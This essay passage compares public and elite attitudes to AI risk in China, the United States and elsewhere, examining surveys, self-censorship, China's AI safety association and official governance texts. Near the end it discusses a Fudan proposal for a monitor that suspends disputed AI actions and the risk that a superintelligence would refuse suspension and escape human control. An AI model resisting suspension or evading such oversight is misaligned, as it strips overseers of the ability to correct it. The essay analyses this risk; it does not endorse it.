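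Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Respondents in most of the other countries, namely Germany, Britain, India, Brazil and South Africa, preferred international regulation. A joint slowdown by the two leading AI powers would therefore need backing from the two publics least attracted to international regulation, though neither result rules out support for a specific agreement.

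Highly educated respondents with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favored safety less strongly than others did. Few such people have any influence over AI, so their answers don't show what officials or executives think.

### Trust in government, income and growth

Countries with less trust in government are not consistently more worried about AI. Americans combine low trust with high concern, and Ipsos explains their pessimism partly by a widespread belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". But trust in government regulation of AI is almost as low in Japan (32%), where only 28% of adults are more concerned than excited. Italians have much more trust in government regulation of AI (50%) and are as worried as Americans.

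The Ipsos results on trust and the Pew results on concern have 21 countries in common, and the correlation between them is about −0.22. With so few countries, a correlation that small could easily be chance. Distrust may still matter within a country, since Pew found that people who are excited about AI generally trust regulators more, but the excitement may cause the trust rather than the reverse. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between trust in government and support for regulating AI.

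Income explains the differences between countries somewhat better. In the Public First poll, people in rich countries were generally the most pessimistic, and people in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil were the most positive. A worker in a poor country may have more to gain from cheap medical advice or tutoring, and fewer office jobs to lose. But Pew's results include many exceptions. South Korea, Israel, Japan and Germany are all rich, yet the share of people who are more concerned than excited is below the median in each, at 16% in South Korea and 21% in Israel. In Brazil, which is poorer, it is 48%.

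Recent growth could explain some of these exceptions, because people whose lives have improved quickly might expect new technology to improve them further. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* found that excitement about AI in 2025 seemed tied to countries' economic outlooks. China's long boom fits this explanation, as does the long stagnation in Italy and Greece. But people in Japan are not especially worried about AI, although its economy has also grown slowly, and Americans are not optimistic, although their economy has grown faster than most rich economies.

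Expectations about the economy fit the American case better than actual growth does. Stanford HAI reports that 33% of Americans thought AI would make their jobs better, compared with 40% worldwide. But this explanation is nearly circular, because expecting AI to harm jobs and the economy is a large part of being worried about AI. It doesn't explain why Americans expect this and South Koreans don't.

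### Use of AI and news about it

People who use AI more tend to fear it less, as the Annenberg survey found among Americans. The Melbourne and KPMG results suggest a similar pattern across countries, with heavier use going with higher trust. More than 80% of employees in China, India, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia reported using AI regularly at work, and their trust in it was similarly high. In most of Europe and North America, about half used it regularly, and between 40% and 48% trusted it.

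Ipsos also found in 2026 that 49% of American workers said AI had saved them time in the past year, compared with 62% across 32 countries. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) shows that 70% of workers with higher incomes reported saving time, compared with 54% of those in low-income households, so living in a rich country does not by itself explain the lower American figure.

These figures come from people who answer surveys online. Stanford HAI points out that estimates of AI adoption in whole populations rank countries very differently, and that in those estimates adoption rises with income per person. If they are right, many of the countries that use AI most are also the most worried about it, and experience with AI can't explain the gap between rich and poor countries. It may still explain part of the gap between China and the United States. As with the American figures, trust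 may also lead to use rather than the reverse.

News coverage is a plausible explanation for the differences in concern between countries, but it is almost untested because none of these surveys measured it. The closest measure available is how much people had heard about AI. Across Pew's 25 countries, the share of people who had heard a lot about AI correlates only weakly with the share who were more concerned than excited (about 0.36), and the correlation could be due to chance. People in Germany, France and Japan had heard at least as much about AI as Americans but were far less concerned.

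The content of news coverage may matter more than the amount. Ipsos finds that people in the English-speaking countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand) are unusually anxious about AI. These countries share much of their media, and the most prominent warnings from AI companies were in English. But Italians, Greeks and Brazilians are as worried as Canadians, and Nigerians, who have a large English-language press, are among the most hopeful. Comparing French-speaking and English-speaking Canadians could be a good test, because they have the same federal government and much the same economy but follow different news. A large difference in their concern would suggest that coverage matters.

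### Online samples

Online surveys in poorer countries leave out the people least familiar with AI, so they should overstate enthusiasm there. Pew found that people with less education were generally more concerned than excited, and that people who are online almost constantly were more likely to be mainly excited.

Results for India show how large the problem can be. The Melbourne and KPMG survey found that over 80% of Indian employees used AI regularly at work, but only 46% of Indian adults in Pew's in-person interviews had heard even a little about AI. Not every adult is an employee, but the two results can hardly describe the same population.

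Weighting helps less than one might hope. Only 5% of Lundgren and Tallberg's Indian respondents had a low level of education, so each of them had to stand in for many others, and the largest weight was above 17. A standard approximation for the design effect of weighting is

1 + (standard deviation of the weights ÷ their mean)²

For India this is 1 + 2.39² = 6.7, so the 2,060 respondents give estimates about as precise as 307 unweighted ones would. In China and the United States, weighting reduces the effective sample size by only about 5%.

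In the Melbourne study, differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education, so they can't be explained merely by the Chinese sample containing more young graduates. But Chinese people who join online panels may still differ from others of the same age and education, for instance because they are more likely to live in cities.

The objection is weaker for young people, since most of them are online. If GlobeScan's survey missed a fifth of Generation Z in China, and half of those it missed thought the dangers of AI very serious, the Chinese figure would rise from 13% to about 20%, still only half the American figure.

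### National habits in answering

If people in some countries are more inclined to agree with survey statements, more of them will agree with both "AI excites me" and "AI makes me nervous." That may explain some of the countries where both figures are high, but it can't explain China, where excitement was among the highest in the world and fewer than half of respondents said they were nervous. Reluctance to criticize a technology that the government promotes could produce China's results.

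Chinese respondents rated every proposal in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment more highly than respondents elsewhere, including proposals with opposite aims. The researchers attribute this to differences in how people use rating scales, so they rely mainly on the forced choices. Those differences may also help explain why Chinese respondents rated the need for regulation at 5.6, the highest of the seven countries.

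A tendency to avoid or favor the ends of a scale is a more serious problem for GlobeScan's results, because GlobeScan reported only the share of people who chose the most extreme answer. The spread of answers in Lundgren and Tallberg's survey roughly measures this tendency. On whether AI requires regulation, the standard deviation was 1.00 in China, 1.59 in the United States and 1.97 in India, so Chinese answers were much closer together.

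Across the seven countries in that survey, the correlation between this spread and GlobeScan's share of "very serious" answers is about 0.84. Seven countries are too few to prove much, and Chinese respondents may have agreed with one another more about regulation. But some of the gap between 40% and 13% probably reflects how readily people in each country choose the strongest answer. GlobeScan could check this by comparing the shares who called the dangers at least "somewhat serious".

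If a survey asks several questions about one subject, statisticians can test whether the resulting scale means the same thing in different countries. When Jungherr and colleagues did this, their combined score for all six military uses of AI failed the strictest test, which a score must pass before national averages can be compared. It passed only when they separated lethal from non-lethal uses. A ranking based on one question about nervousness or trust can't be tested in this way.

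The experiment avoided this problem by making respondents choose between options, and Chinese respondents put less weight on safety than Americans, Germans and Britons did. Rating scales therefore don't fully explain the difference between China and the West, though the difference is probably smaller than GlobeScan's figures suggest.

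## The Chinese public

In September 2026 China's state news agency, Xinhua, published *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?*, which cites a survey in which 69% of people in China thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks. The article attributes this optimism to how useful people find AI day to day, to tighter legal protections, and to the public's long experience of fast change. The 69% figure matches the Melbourne and KPMG study, in which 35% of Americans gave the same answer.

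Chinese approval of AI varies with what a survey asks. *Глас от Пекин*, a Bulgarian summary of a Guardian essay by the Beijing-based writer Lavender Au, cites a survey in which 93% of Chinese respondents expected AI to improve their daily lives. Semafor's *China’s trust of AI is higher than the US’* (2025) reports a survey by Edelman, a public relations firm, in which 54% of Chinese respondents embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17% of Americans. Many Chinese people who expect AI to be useful evidently don't want more of it.

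A respondent might approve of AI because they like it, because they fear falling behind, or because AI is government policy and disagreeing seems unwise. If most approval comes from enthusiasm, the Chinese government can probably count on public support for fast development. If much of it comes from fear or caution, that support could weaken quickly once many people lose their jobs to AI.

### Attitudes from 2019 to 2023

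The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, surveyed 4,000 adult internet users in July 2019 and 5,000 in July 2023. It picked 20 cities to represent 287 cities with 560 million people, and used quotas to match each city's population. *Cognition and Empowerment* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) found that people became less optimistic about AI over the four years. Agreement with the statement "I worry about AI harms" rose by nearly 10 points, among younger and older people and among those with and without degrees.

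The researchers converted answers on a five-point scale into scores out of 100, so these points are not percentages of people, and the same average can come from a mostly neutral public or a sharply divided one. The rise is too large to be due to chance, though. Even if answers were spread as widely as possible, the margin of error on the change would be about 2 points for random samples of this size.

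The surveys also found more anxiety about failing to keep up with technology, especially among people over 35 and people without degrees. Agreement that Chinese AI was among the best in the world fell from about 70 points to 60, a drop that Yang and Zhang attribute partly to ChatGPT. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek may since have restored some confidence in Chinese AI.

American concern also rose over much of this period, so the two publics may have moved in the same direction from very different starting points. Most Chinese people saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI even as they grew more worried. The share was 78% in an Ipsos survey published in January 2022 and above 85% in Stanford's 2026 report.

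### Students at Tsinghua and Peking University

Few surveys in China have asked about the more extreme risks of AI. In April 2024, Corvino and Li put translated American poll questions to 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the country's two leading universities (*Survey*, 2024). They recruited the students through Treehole, an online platform that each university restricts to its current students, and paid them 3 to 20 yuan ($0.42 to $2.80).

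| Question | Chinese students, 2024 | American adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause large AI systems for at least six months | 35% support, 43% oppose | 51% support, 25% oppose (Rethink Priorities); 58–61% support, 19–23% oppose (YouGov) |
| Worry about AI's effects in daily life | 49% mostly or entirely unworried, 20% neutral, 31% worried | 72% worried little or not at all (Rethink Priorities) |
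| Government should regulate AI | 85% agree, 6% disagree | 70% favor a federal agency, 21% oppose (Rethink Priorities) |
| AI will become more intelligent than people | 50% agree, 33% disagree | 67% at least moderately likely (Rethink Priorities) |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% agree, 64% disagree | 44% very or somewhat likely (YouGov) |

The students were much less worried than the Americans about extinction, but no less worried about AI's effect on their daily lives. Even if neutral students are counted as unworried, 69% were unworried about this effect, compared with 72% of the Americans. Corvino and Li describe the students as unconcerned and attribute this to their optimism. But 80% of the students expected AI to do more good than harm and at most 69% were unworried about their daily lives, so at least 11% were optimistic about AI's effect on society but worried about its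 effect on their daily lives.

Many people who did not support a pause still wanted rules for AI. The Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence, a research organization in Beijing, found a similar pattern in a separate Chinese sample. Only 27% supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 6% supported a pause on all research into large models, but 91% wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for large models used in social services. The question about the framework mentioned no drawbacks, so it was much easier to agree with.

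61% of the students disagreed that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", and 26% agreed. Support for cooperation may be lower than 61%, because students who thought AI would be dangerous whatever the two governments did would also have disagreed.

The students ranked AI that doesn't share human goals last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans also ranked AI last when Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question. When the Chinese students were asked which risk from AI concerned them most, they chose surveillance or loss of privacy most often (27%), followed by existential risk.

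These students don't represent the Chinese public. They are young, live in Beijing, and attend selective universities with prominent AI programs, so they have unusually good prospects in an economy that uses more AI. Students who answer a paid survey on a campus platform may also differ from their classmates. Corvino and Li estimated that about 60% of students at the two universities were men, the same share as in their sample, but neither university publishes the real figure. The results are more useful as a sign of what China's future officials and engineers thought in 2024, before most people had heard of AI agents.

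### Decades of material gains

The simplest explanation for Chinese approval of AI is that it is sincere. China's high-speed rail network grew from nothing in 2003 to about 50,000 kilometers in 2025. The country went almost directly from cash to mobile payments, which reached people who had never had a bank card. Anyone over 40 has seen new technology arrive along with higher incomes and better transport, so it would be odd for them to expect the next technology to make them worse off.

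AI also has uses that people can see. Au describes online traders in Yiwu, home of the world's largest wholesale market, who use AI to translate their livestreams for foreign customers. In KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 76% of Chinese employees said AI had improved efficiency, quality or innovation at work.

A smaller share of workers in China than in the United States may have reason to feel threatened by today's AI, which is best at desk work. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* estimates that about 72% of China's workers have jobs that require their physical presence, compared with 47% in the United States. ChinaTalk calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, but the gap is large enough to remain even if the estimates are well off.

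Chinese people have also heard less about AI catastrophe. New Savanna's *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026) quotes a New York Times article by Vivian Wang, who suggests that the optimism may reflect how companies have deployed AI in China and how officials and industry leaders talk about it. If American concern jumped in 2023 partly because the heads of AI companies warned of extinction, a public that heard fewer such warnings would worry less. Its survey answers would be sincere but would depend on what the media had covered.

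This explanation fits young people least well. Economic growth has slowed, and many people in their twenties doubt that they will live better than their parents did. According to ChinaTalk, younger respondents reported more anxiety about their occupations in a September 2025 survey of more than 3,000 internet users by Tencent Research Institute.

### The "last bus"

Zilan Qian argues in the magazine Asterisk that some of what looks like enthusiasm for AI is fear of being left behind. In the late 1990s the Chinese government closed, merged or shrank much of its state industry, and more than 24 million state workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999. In Tiexi, an industrial district of the northeastern city of Shenyang, half of the 300,000 industrial workers were laid off. They lost benefits as well as wages, because their employers had provided housing, medical care, schools and pensions.

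During the same decade the economy of the Pearl River Delta in the south grew almost eightfold. Because some people were getting rich while others lost everything, many concluded that the losers had been lazy or slow to adapt. Officials encouraged this view by presenting the reforms as inevitable and urging people to seize new opportunities. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, the fear that anyone who misses the current opportunity will never get another.

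Qian describes the same behavior in later waves of change. People crowded into stadiums to shout English phrases around 2000, and millions learned to code in the 2010s. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. In 2026 thousands lined up outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, on their phones, despite several government warnings about its security.

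In Qian's account, frightened people adopt AI eagerly when they believe that nobody can stop the change and nobody will help them if they fall behind. Americans who demand a pause or stricter rules believe that the change can still be steered. Chinese workers in the 1990s had no way to steer the changes they faced.

Most survey questions can't separate this fear from enthusiasm. Someone who enjoys using AI and expects it to raise her income would say that it has more benefits than drawbacks. So would someone who dislikes AI but sees a benefit in learning it because he thinks people who can't use it will be unemployable. Questions about trust are just as ambiguous, because a respondent may trust what AI produces or only trust that it will be important. Someone may even think AI is good for the nation but bad for people like themselves. Qian quotes the economist Huihua Nie, who similarly defended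 the reforms of the 1990s by comparing them to major surgery needed to save the patient's life.

Several surveys of job worries support Qian. *AI会不会抢走工作？* (刘, 2026), a China News Service report, describes a survey by the technology company Tencent and Fudan University in which 54.3% of respondents feared that AI would take their jobs. A larger share, 62.0%, feared that people who understood AI better would replace them, which is almost exactly the fear of missing the bus. Skilled users scored 10.8 points higher than beginners on an index of anxiety and 20.3 points higher on confidence that they could adapt.

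The difference between skilled users and beginners is hard to explain if Chinese people use AI simply because they like it. In the United States, heavy users are less worried than non-users. However, Tencent's report gives no sample size, and the company sells AI products, so it has some interest in persuading people that they need to learn to use them. HK01's *城大調查：港人用AI意願上升* describes a study that found the opposite pattern in Hong Kong, which has a different history and economy from the mainland. People there who understood AI better were less afraid of being replaced, after controlling for traits such as age and income.

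Other mainland surveys also find both hope and worry about AI. In the Tencent Research Institute survey, nearly 80% worried that AI would devalue their professional skills. In a Citi survey of 1,800 people in China about AI products, most users were both anxious about jobs and optimistic about new ways to earn money. The People's Daily reported in 2025 that 72% of young respondents were worried about "high-quality employment and the impact of AI technology", though this wording also covers people worried about finding a good job for reasons unrelated to AI.

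People in China have reason to worry about jobs. Between 2021 and 2025, online vacancies fell about 10 percentage points further in the occupations most exposed to AI than in others, according to The Insider's *В Китае с 2021 года число вакансий в профессиях, уязвимых для ИИ*, a Russian summary of a Bloomberg analysis. Youth unemployment reached nearly 19% in the summer of 2026.

The weaker part of Qian's argument is the link to the 1990s. Many of today's most anxious workers were small children then, or not yet born, and high youth unemployment alone could explain their anxiety. If the layoffs still affect attitudes, people in the northeast should be more fearful about AI than people of the same age in the south, and quicker to learn it. But Qian holds that the attitude has since spread across classes and regions, so finding no such difference would not refute the argument. The claim that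 approval and fear can coexist doesn't depend on this history, and the job surveys support it well.

### Self-censorship

Some respondents may also give the answer they think is safe. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs lists self-censorship among the main problems of polling in China, along with a closed media environment and the difficulty of drawing a representative sample. AI is central to the government's economic plans, and respondents can't be sure who will see their answers. Corvino and Li's survey was anonymous, but students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid. The researchers acknowledge that the students' strong support for regulation and for cooperation with the United States was in line with government preferences.

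A list experiment can estimate how many people hide an opinion. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups and shows each group a list of statements. Both lists contain the same harmless statements, but one also contains a sensitive statement. Respondents say how many statements they agree with, but not which ones, so any difference between the groups' average counts must come from people who agree with the sensitive statement.

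Suppose 1,000 people see four harmless statements and agree with 2.10 of them on average. Another 1,000 see the same four plus "China is developing AI too fast", and agree with 2.45 on average. The difference is

2.45 − 2.10 = 0.35

so about 35% of people think China is moving too fast. If only 20% say so when a pollster asks a third group directly, then about 15% of people are hiding that opinion.

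This protection makes the estimate much less precise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on the 35% is

1.96 × √(1²/1,000 + 1²/1,000) = 0.088

or about 9 points, compared with 2.5 points for the direct question put to 1,000 people. The method also assumes that the extra statement doesn't change how people answer the others. And it protects nobody who agrees with all five statements, because a count of five gives everything away, so some people may still understate their total.

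List experiments on politics in China have found a lot of self-censorship. *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2019) used four of them in an online survey and found that direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) found that more than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in list experiments.

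Neither the student survey nor the Academy's surveys report a list experiment, so the amount of self-censorship about AI has to be guessed from other evidence. People probably censor themselves less about AI than about the Party, since criticizing a chatbot is much safer than criticizing the government. If 26% of people were hiding a negative view of AI, the share who see more benefits than risks would fall from 69% to 43%, still above the American 35%. Self-censorship could therefore account for much of the difference between the two countries, but probably not all of it.

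Chinese respondents also voice many worries. The students named surveillance as their top concern about AI, even though their government runs one of the world's largest surveillance systems and they had already given their WeChat IDs. A state institute published the finding that optimism had declined. Answers vary even on foreign policy, according to Yawei Liu of the Carter Center, quoted in The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026) about a survey of 2,506 mainland adults.

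People in China may feel especially safe admitting that they worry about jobs, because the government shares that worry. In October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to "exercise prudence" over the pace of AI deployment in labor-intensive industries, according to Sinification's *China’s AI Jobs Problem*. Surveys may therefore measure worry about jobs fairly well but miss more of the worry about how the state uses AI.

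The nine-country survey on military AI by Jungherr and colleagues contains a small hint of this. Of about 1,000 participants in China, 897 answered a question about whether AI would help political parties manipulate voters, while 957 answered one about job losses. Some people may have avoided the question because it was sensitive, or may have found it irrelevant in a country without competitive national elections.

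### Fraud, survival and loss of control

Fraud is the form of AI misuse that has caught the public's attention. In the Academy's 2023 survey, 49% of respondents had followed news about criminals using AI for telecom fraud, more than had followed any other recent AI story on the list. That May, police had publicized a case in which fraudsters used AI to take 4.3 million yuan (about $600,000) from a businessman in Fuzhou within ten minutes. People can follow a story without being afraid, but Yang and Zhang found that they paid most attention to AI news that could affect them personally.

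The best recent evidence on loss of control also comes from Jungherr and colleagues, who interviewed their Chinese sample in January 2026. Respondents rated their agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Average in China |
|---|---|
| Machines must never decide over life and death without human control | 5.49 |
| AI will help the government plan and manage crises | 5.39 |
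| AI will greatly expand China's economy | 5.36 |
| Uncontrolled AI development could threaten human survival | 4.89 |
| AI could cause large-scale job losses | 4.67 |
| AI will make parties better able to manipulate voters | 4.55 |
| People could lose control over their lives as AI makes more decisions | 4.20 |

Chinese respondents agreed more with the claims about AI's benefits than with those about its risks, but on average they leaned toward agreeing with all of them. Of the four risks, they agreed most that uncontrolled AI could threaten human survival, and the difference between this and job losses was statistically significant. This conflicts with the view that the Chinese public does not fear an AI catastrophe. A question about whether respondents approve of AI would not have revealed this concern.

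The averages don't show how many people agreed, but the spread of answers allows a rough estimate. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 6 in 10 people leaned toward agreeing with the statement about human survival, and slightly more than 4 in 10 with the one about losing control over their lives.

Less than two years earlier, only 17% of the elite students had agreed that AI could threaten the human race. Opinion may have changed, and the students were an unusual group, but the difference in wording probably matters more. Jungherr and colleagues asked about "uncontrolled" development, while the students had to judge whether AI posed a threat at all. Someone who trusts the Chinese government to control AI could agree that uncontrolled development would be dangerous and still not expect it to happen.

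The statement about losing control over one's life is also only loosely related to an AI system that people can't stop, since it could make respondents think of an algorithm that sets a delivery driver's route or rejects a loan application. Chinese respondents were almost neutral about the statement, perhaps because many already live with such systems and find them tolerable. They agreed much more strongly that machines must never decide over life and death, which fits their weaker support for the autonomous defense system in the same survey.

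## China's leaders, scientists and companies

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, a group of Chinese scientists and policy experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They described it as China's version of an AI safety institute, the kind of government-backed body that Britain and the United States had set up to study the dangers of advanced AI and test companies' models. CnAISDA has shown few signs of doing its own testing. Some of its founders had warned about frontier AI for years, and the association's limits suggest that they had gained only limited influence.

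### From a few scientists to a national body

The most detailed account of the association is by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, who drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. They single out four people who helped build it:

- Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and China's only Turing Award winner
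- Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the State Council
- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who leads a Tsinghua center on international security
- Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on AI ethics and safety

Fu's name isn't on the association's website, but she wrote a newspaper article about its launch. The association's address and phone number are at Tsinghua.

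Some Chinese technical experts were worried about catastrophic AI risks by the late 2010s. The concern first became prominent in policy in 2021, when an advisory body that Xue chaired for the science ministry published ethical norms. One was to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

At international meetings, these experts then found foreign allies and an institution to copy. In 2023 Zeng and other Chinese academics signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. That November, at the Bletchley Park summit, China joined the United States, the European Union and others in declaring that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the same summit. At a conference in June 2024, several Chinese panelists said they would like China to have one too.

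A month later the Communist Party's leadership included a system for supervising and regulating AI safety among its goals for the next five years. Several groups then tried to become the official Chinese institute. New bodies appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a national institute. The government did not have to choose between them, because CnAISDA is a network of existing organizations. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and research groups under the industry ministry.

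### What CnAISDA can and cannot do

CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in international discussions of AI safety. It also advises the government. CnAISDA's leaders say they have official support, which Singer and colleagues find credible, although its exact relationship with the government is unclear. If a Chinese company built a model that could help someone make a nerve agent, CnAISDA could warn officials or raise the matter with foreign institutes, but its known role gives it no power to demand access to the model or stop its release.

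Some of the association's members test models for answers that could damage China's image and, in some cases, for dangerous abilities, such as giving advice on making hazardous chemicals. Singer and colleagues say the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little to do with AI and mostly serves industry. It may be there to handle administration, or to represent economic development in a network that would otherwise lean toward safety.

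Like CnAISDA, the newer institutes in Canada, France and India spread the role over several existing bodies, so CnAISDA looks less unusual beside them than beside the British institute. It is weak compared with Britain's but more focused on loss of control than those of France and India. CnAISDA made catastrophic risks a central concern, whereas France and India did not mention that advanced AI might be hard to control when they announced their institutes in January 2025.

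Singer and colleagues published their study in June 2025, so it can't show whether the AI break-ins of 2026 gave the association more influence. They also relied heavily on interviews, and people close to a new organization may overstate how much officials listen to it.

### Leaders and official texts

Chinese leaders' statements about AI safety are hard to interpret because the word they use, *anquan*, means both safety and security. An *anquan* problem can be a model that escapes human control, a data leak or a politically embarrassing answer. The 2024 Party decision that set a goal for AI *anquan* listed AI alongside pandemics and cybersecurity, which suggests large-scale dangers, but the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A provincial official later wrote in the People's Daily calling for research on the controllability of general-purpose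 models. Officials at different levels could interpret the same goal differently.

In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body of about two dozen people, that AI brought unprecedented opportunities along with risks China had not met before. He wanted systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies, but he also called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software. Two months later, Singer and colleagues took a recent speech by Xi as a sign that the people behind CnAISDA might be influencing the leadership.

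By November 2026 Xi was using almost the same words as Xue's advisory body had in 2021. At a meeting with President Trump in Shenzhen, he said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This shows that worry about control had become acceptable for Chinese officials to express. It doesn't prove that the experts persuaded Xi, since Chinese diplomats had also heard similar language abroad.

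Two official documents from 2025 turned this language into recommendations. China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Most of its 13 points concern development, such as computing infrastructure, data, open-source models and help for poorer countries. Its main safety point recommends testing models for risks, managing them according to how dangerous they are, and sharing information about threats.

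The AI Safety Governance Framework, published by a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, is more technical. The first version, from 2024, already raised the possibility that AI systems might one day try to take control from people. The second, released that September, gave more attention to loss of control and to models that make it easier to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It recommends that people be able to step in and shut a system down. Neither document sets penalties for companies that ignore it.

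| Text | Legal force | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on synthetic media, 2022 | Binding | Label AI-generated content clearly |
| Rules on generative AI, 2023 | Binding | Assess services for security, mainly to prevent politically sensitive output |
| Rules on human-like AI, in force July 2026 | Binding | Protect people who use AI companions and similar services |
| Ethical norms, 2021 | Voluntary | Keep AI under human control |
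| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | Voluntary | Test for risks, share information about threats, cooperate internationally |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | Voluntary | Prepare for misuse and loss of control, and keep the ability to intervene |

### Content, stability and growth first

The binding rules in the table cover services that people in China use every day and reflect the government's main worries. Singer and colleagues conclude that officials saw dangers in future AI systems, but that their immediate priority was "content security", meaning that AI should not undermine the Party's control of information. Economic growth became more important after the COVID-19 lockdowns. The government's first draft of the generative AI rules was restrictive, but the final version of July 2023 gave development and safety equal weight.

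The rules on human-like AI also serve social stability. They cover chatbots that imitate a human personality and can form an emotional bond with a user. A draft from December 2025 would have made providers remind people that they were talking to a machine, and have an employee take over if a user threatened suicide. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were going to disable custom human-like agents ahead of the rules. The lack of binding rules on frontier risks is a choice, since Chinese regulators can evidently make the largest companies change a product.

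American law has developed in almost the opposite way. Laws such as New York's RAISE Act bind frontier developers, but no American government could make chatbots follow an official political line without violating the Constitution. At the national level, though, both countries handle the most extreme risks mostly through voluntary measures, such as the White House accord and the Chinese framework.

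China's rules could make it easier to regulate frontier AI later. Companies already have to assess the security of AI services they offer to the public, and regulators could add tests for help with weapons or hacking to those assessments. But an office that is good at finding forbidden political content won't necessarily be able to tell whether a model could help design a pathogen. The generative AI rules also apply only to services offered to the public. The break-in at Hugging Face began during an internal test, and those rules would not have required a Chinese company to do an assessment before a similar test.

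### Scientists who warn and scientists who doubt

Yao has given some of the starkest warnings by any Chinese scientist. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He thought the destruction could come either from the nature of the machines, which people might lose control of, or from malicious people misusing them. Because he spoke at a prominent conference in China, his warning is hard to dismiss as meant only for foreigners.

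Several of his colleagues have taken similar positions. Xue and Yao helped write a 2024 article in *Science* that warned that humans could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI. Zeng has briefed the UN Security Council on the possibility of extinction, and he directs a Beijing institute that appears to test Chinese models for safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua, was a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio led. Zhang and Yao also help convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists issue joint warnings.

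Technical work on AI safety has grown alongside the statements. Chinese researchers have published long reviews of methods for making AI systems follow human intentions. They also developed SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions that covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. Such work takes months, so it is better evidence of sustained interest than a signature on an open letter. However, a test for misuse shows little about whether people could keep control of the model.

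Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is more skeptical about today's models. Like Yann LeCun, he thinks general intelligence will need a different approach, and he has long argued that systems trained on huge amounts of data lack real understanding. Yet in 2023 he urged China to pursue general intelligence with the same determination it had brought to its early nuclear weapons and satellite programs. Doubts about current models can therefore lead people to build something more powerful rather than worry less about AI.

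Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a group at Fudan University in Shanghai, approach the subject through philosophy in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, released in June. They call the risk from artificial superintelligence (ASI) "existential", mainly in the sense that it could change what it is to be human, rather than that everyone might die, because people would live inside intelligent systems instead of using them as tools. They call this a "spherical" risk, after the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk's theory of the spaces that people share. On this view, sorting AI products into risk levels, as the EU's AI Act does, misses the problem, because the danger lies in the whole relationship between people and machines.

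Yang and colleagues propose an "intelligent contract" between people and AI. A monitoring system would look for ethical conflicts as they arose, suspend any disputed action and leave the decision to people. The system would use four-valued logic, which typically adds "both" and "neither" to "true" and "false", so that it could record a conflict without resolving it immediately. For example, if there were strong reasons both for a hospital's AI to reveal a patient's diagnosis to a relative and for it to keep the diagnosis private, the system would mark the question as conflicted and leave it to a doctor.

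That could work for a system that accepts being suspended, but the hard case is one that doesn't. Yang and colleagues point out that a state that entered a contract out of necessity may withdraw once it becomes strong enough, and a superintelligence would be strong enough to do the same. They hope to avoid the problem by basing the contract on a positive relationship instead of mutual need, but a system would need the right goals before it valued the relationship, and alignment researchers haven't worked out how to give it those goals.

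The report's advisers come from Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and other prominent institutions, which shows that superintelligence is a respectable academic subject in China. But the report is mostly philosophical and isn't evidence of what engineers at Chinese AI companies believe. The warnings from Yao and Zeng aren't evidence of this either, because both are prominent partly for speaking out. Measuring how common their views are would require a survey of randomly selected Chinese AI researchers, with enough anonymity for them to disagree with their employers and the government.

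### Company promises and published tests

Chinese companies have made safety promises much like those of their American rivals. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments organized by an industry alliance with close ties to a research academy under the industry ministry. They promised to test their models by trying to make them misbehave, protect data, be more open about risks and support research on frontier safety. Each company could decide for itself how much testing was enough and what to publish.

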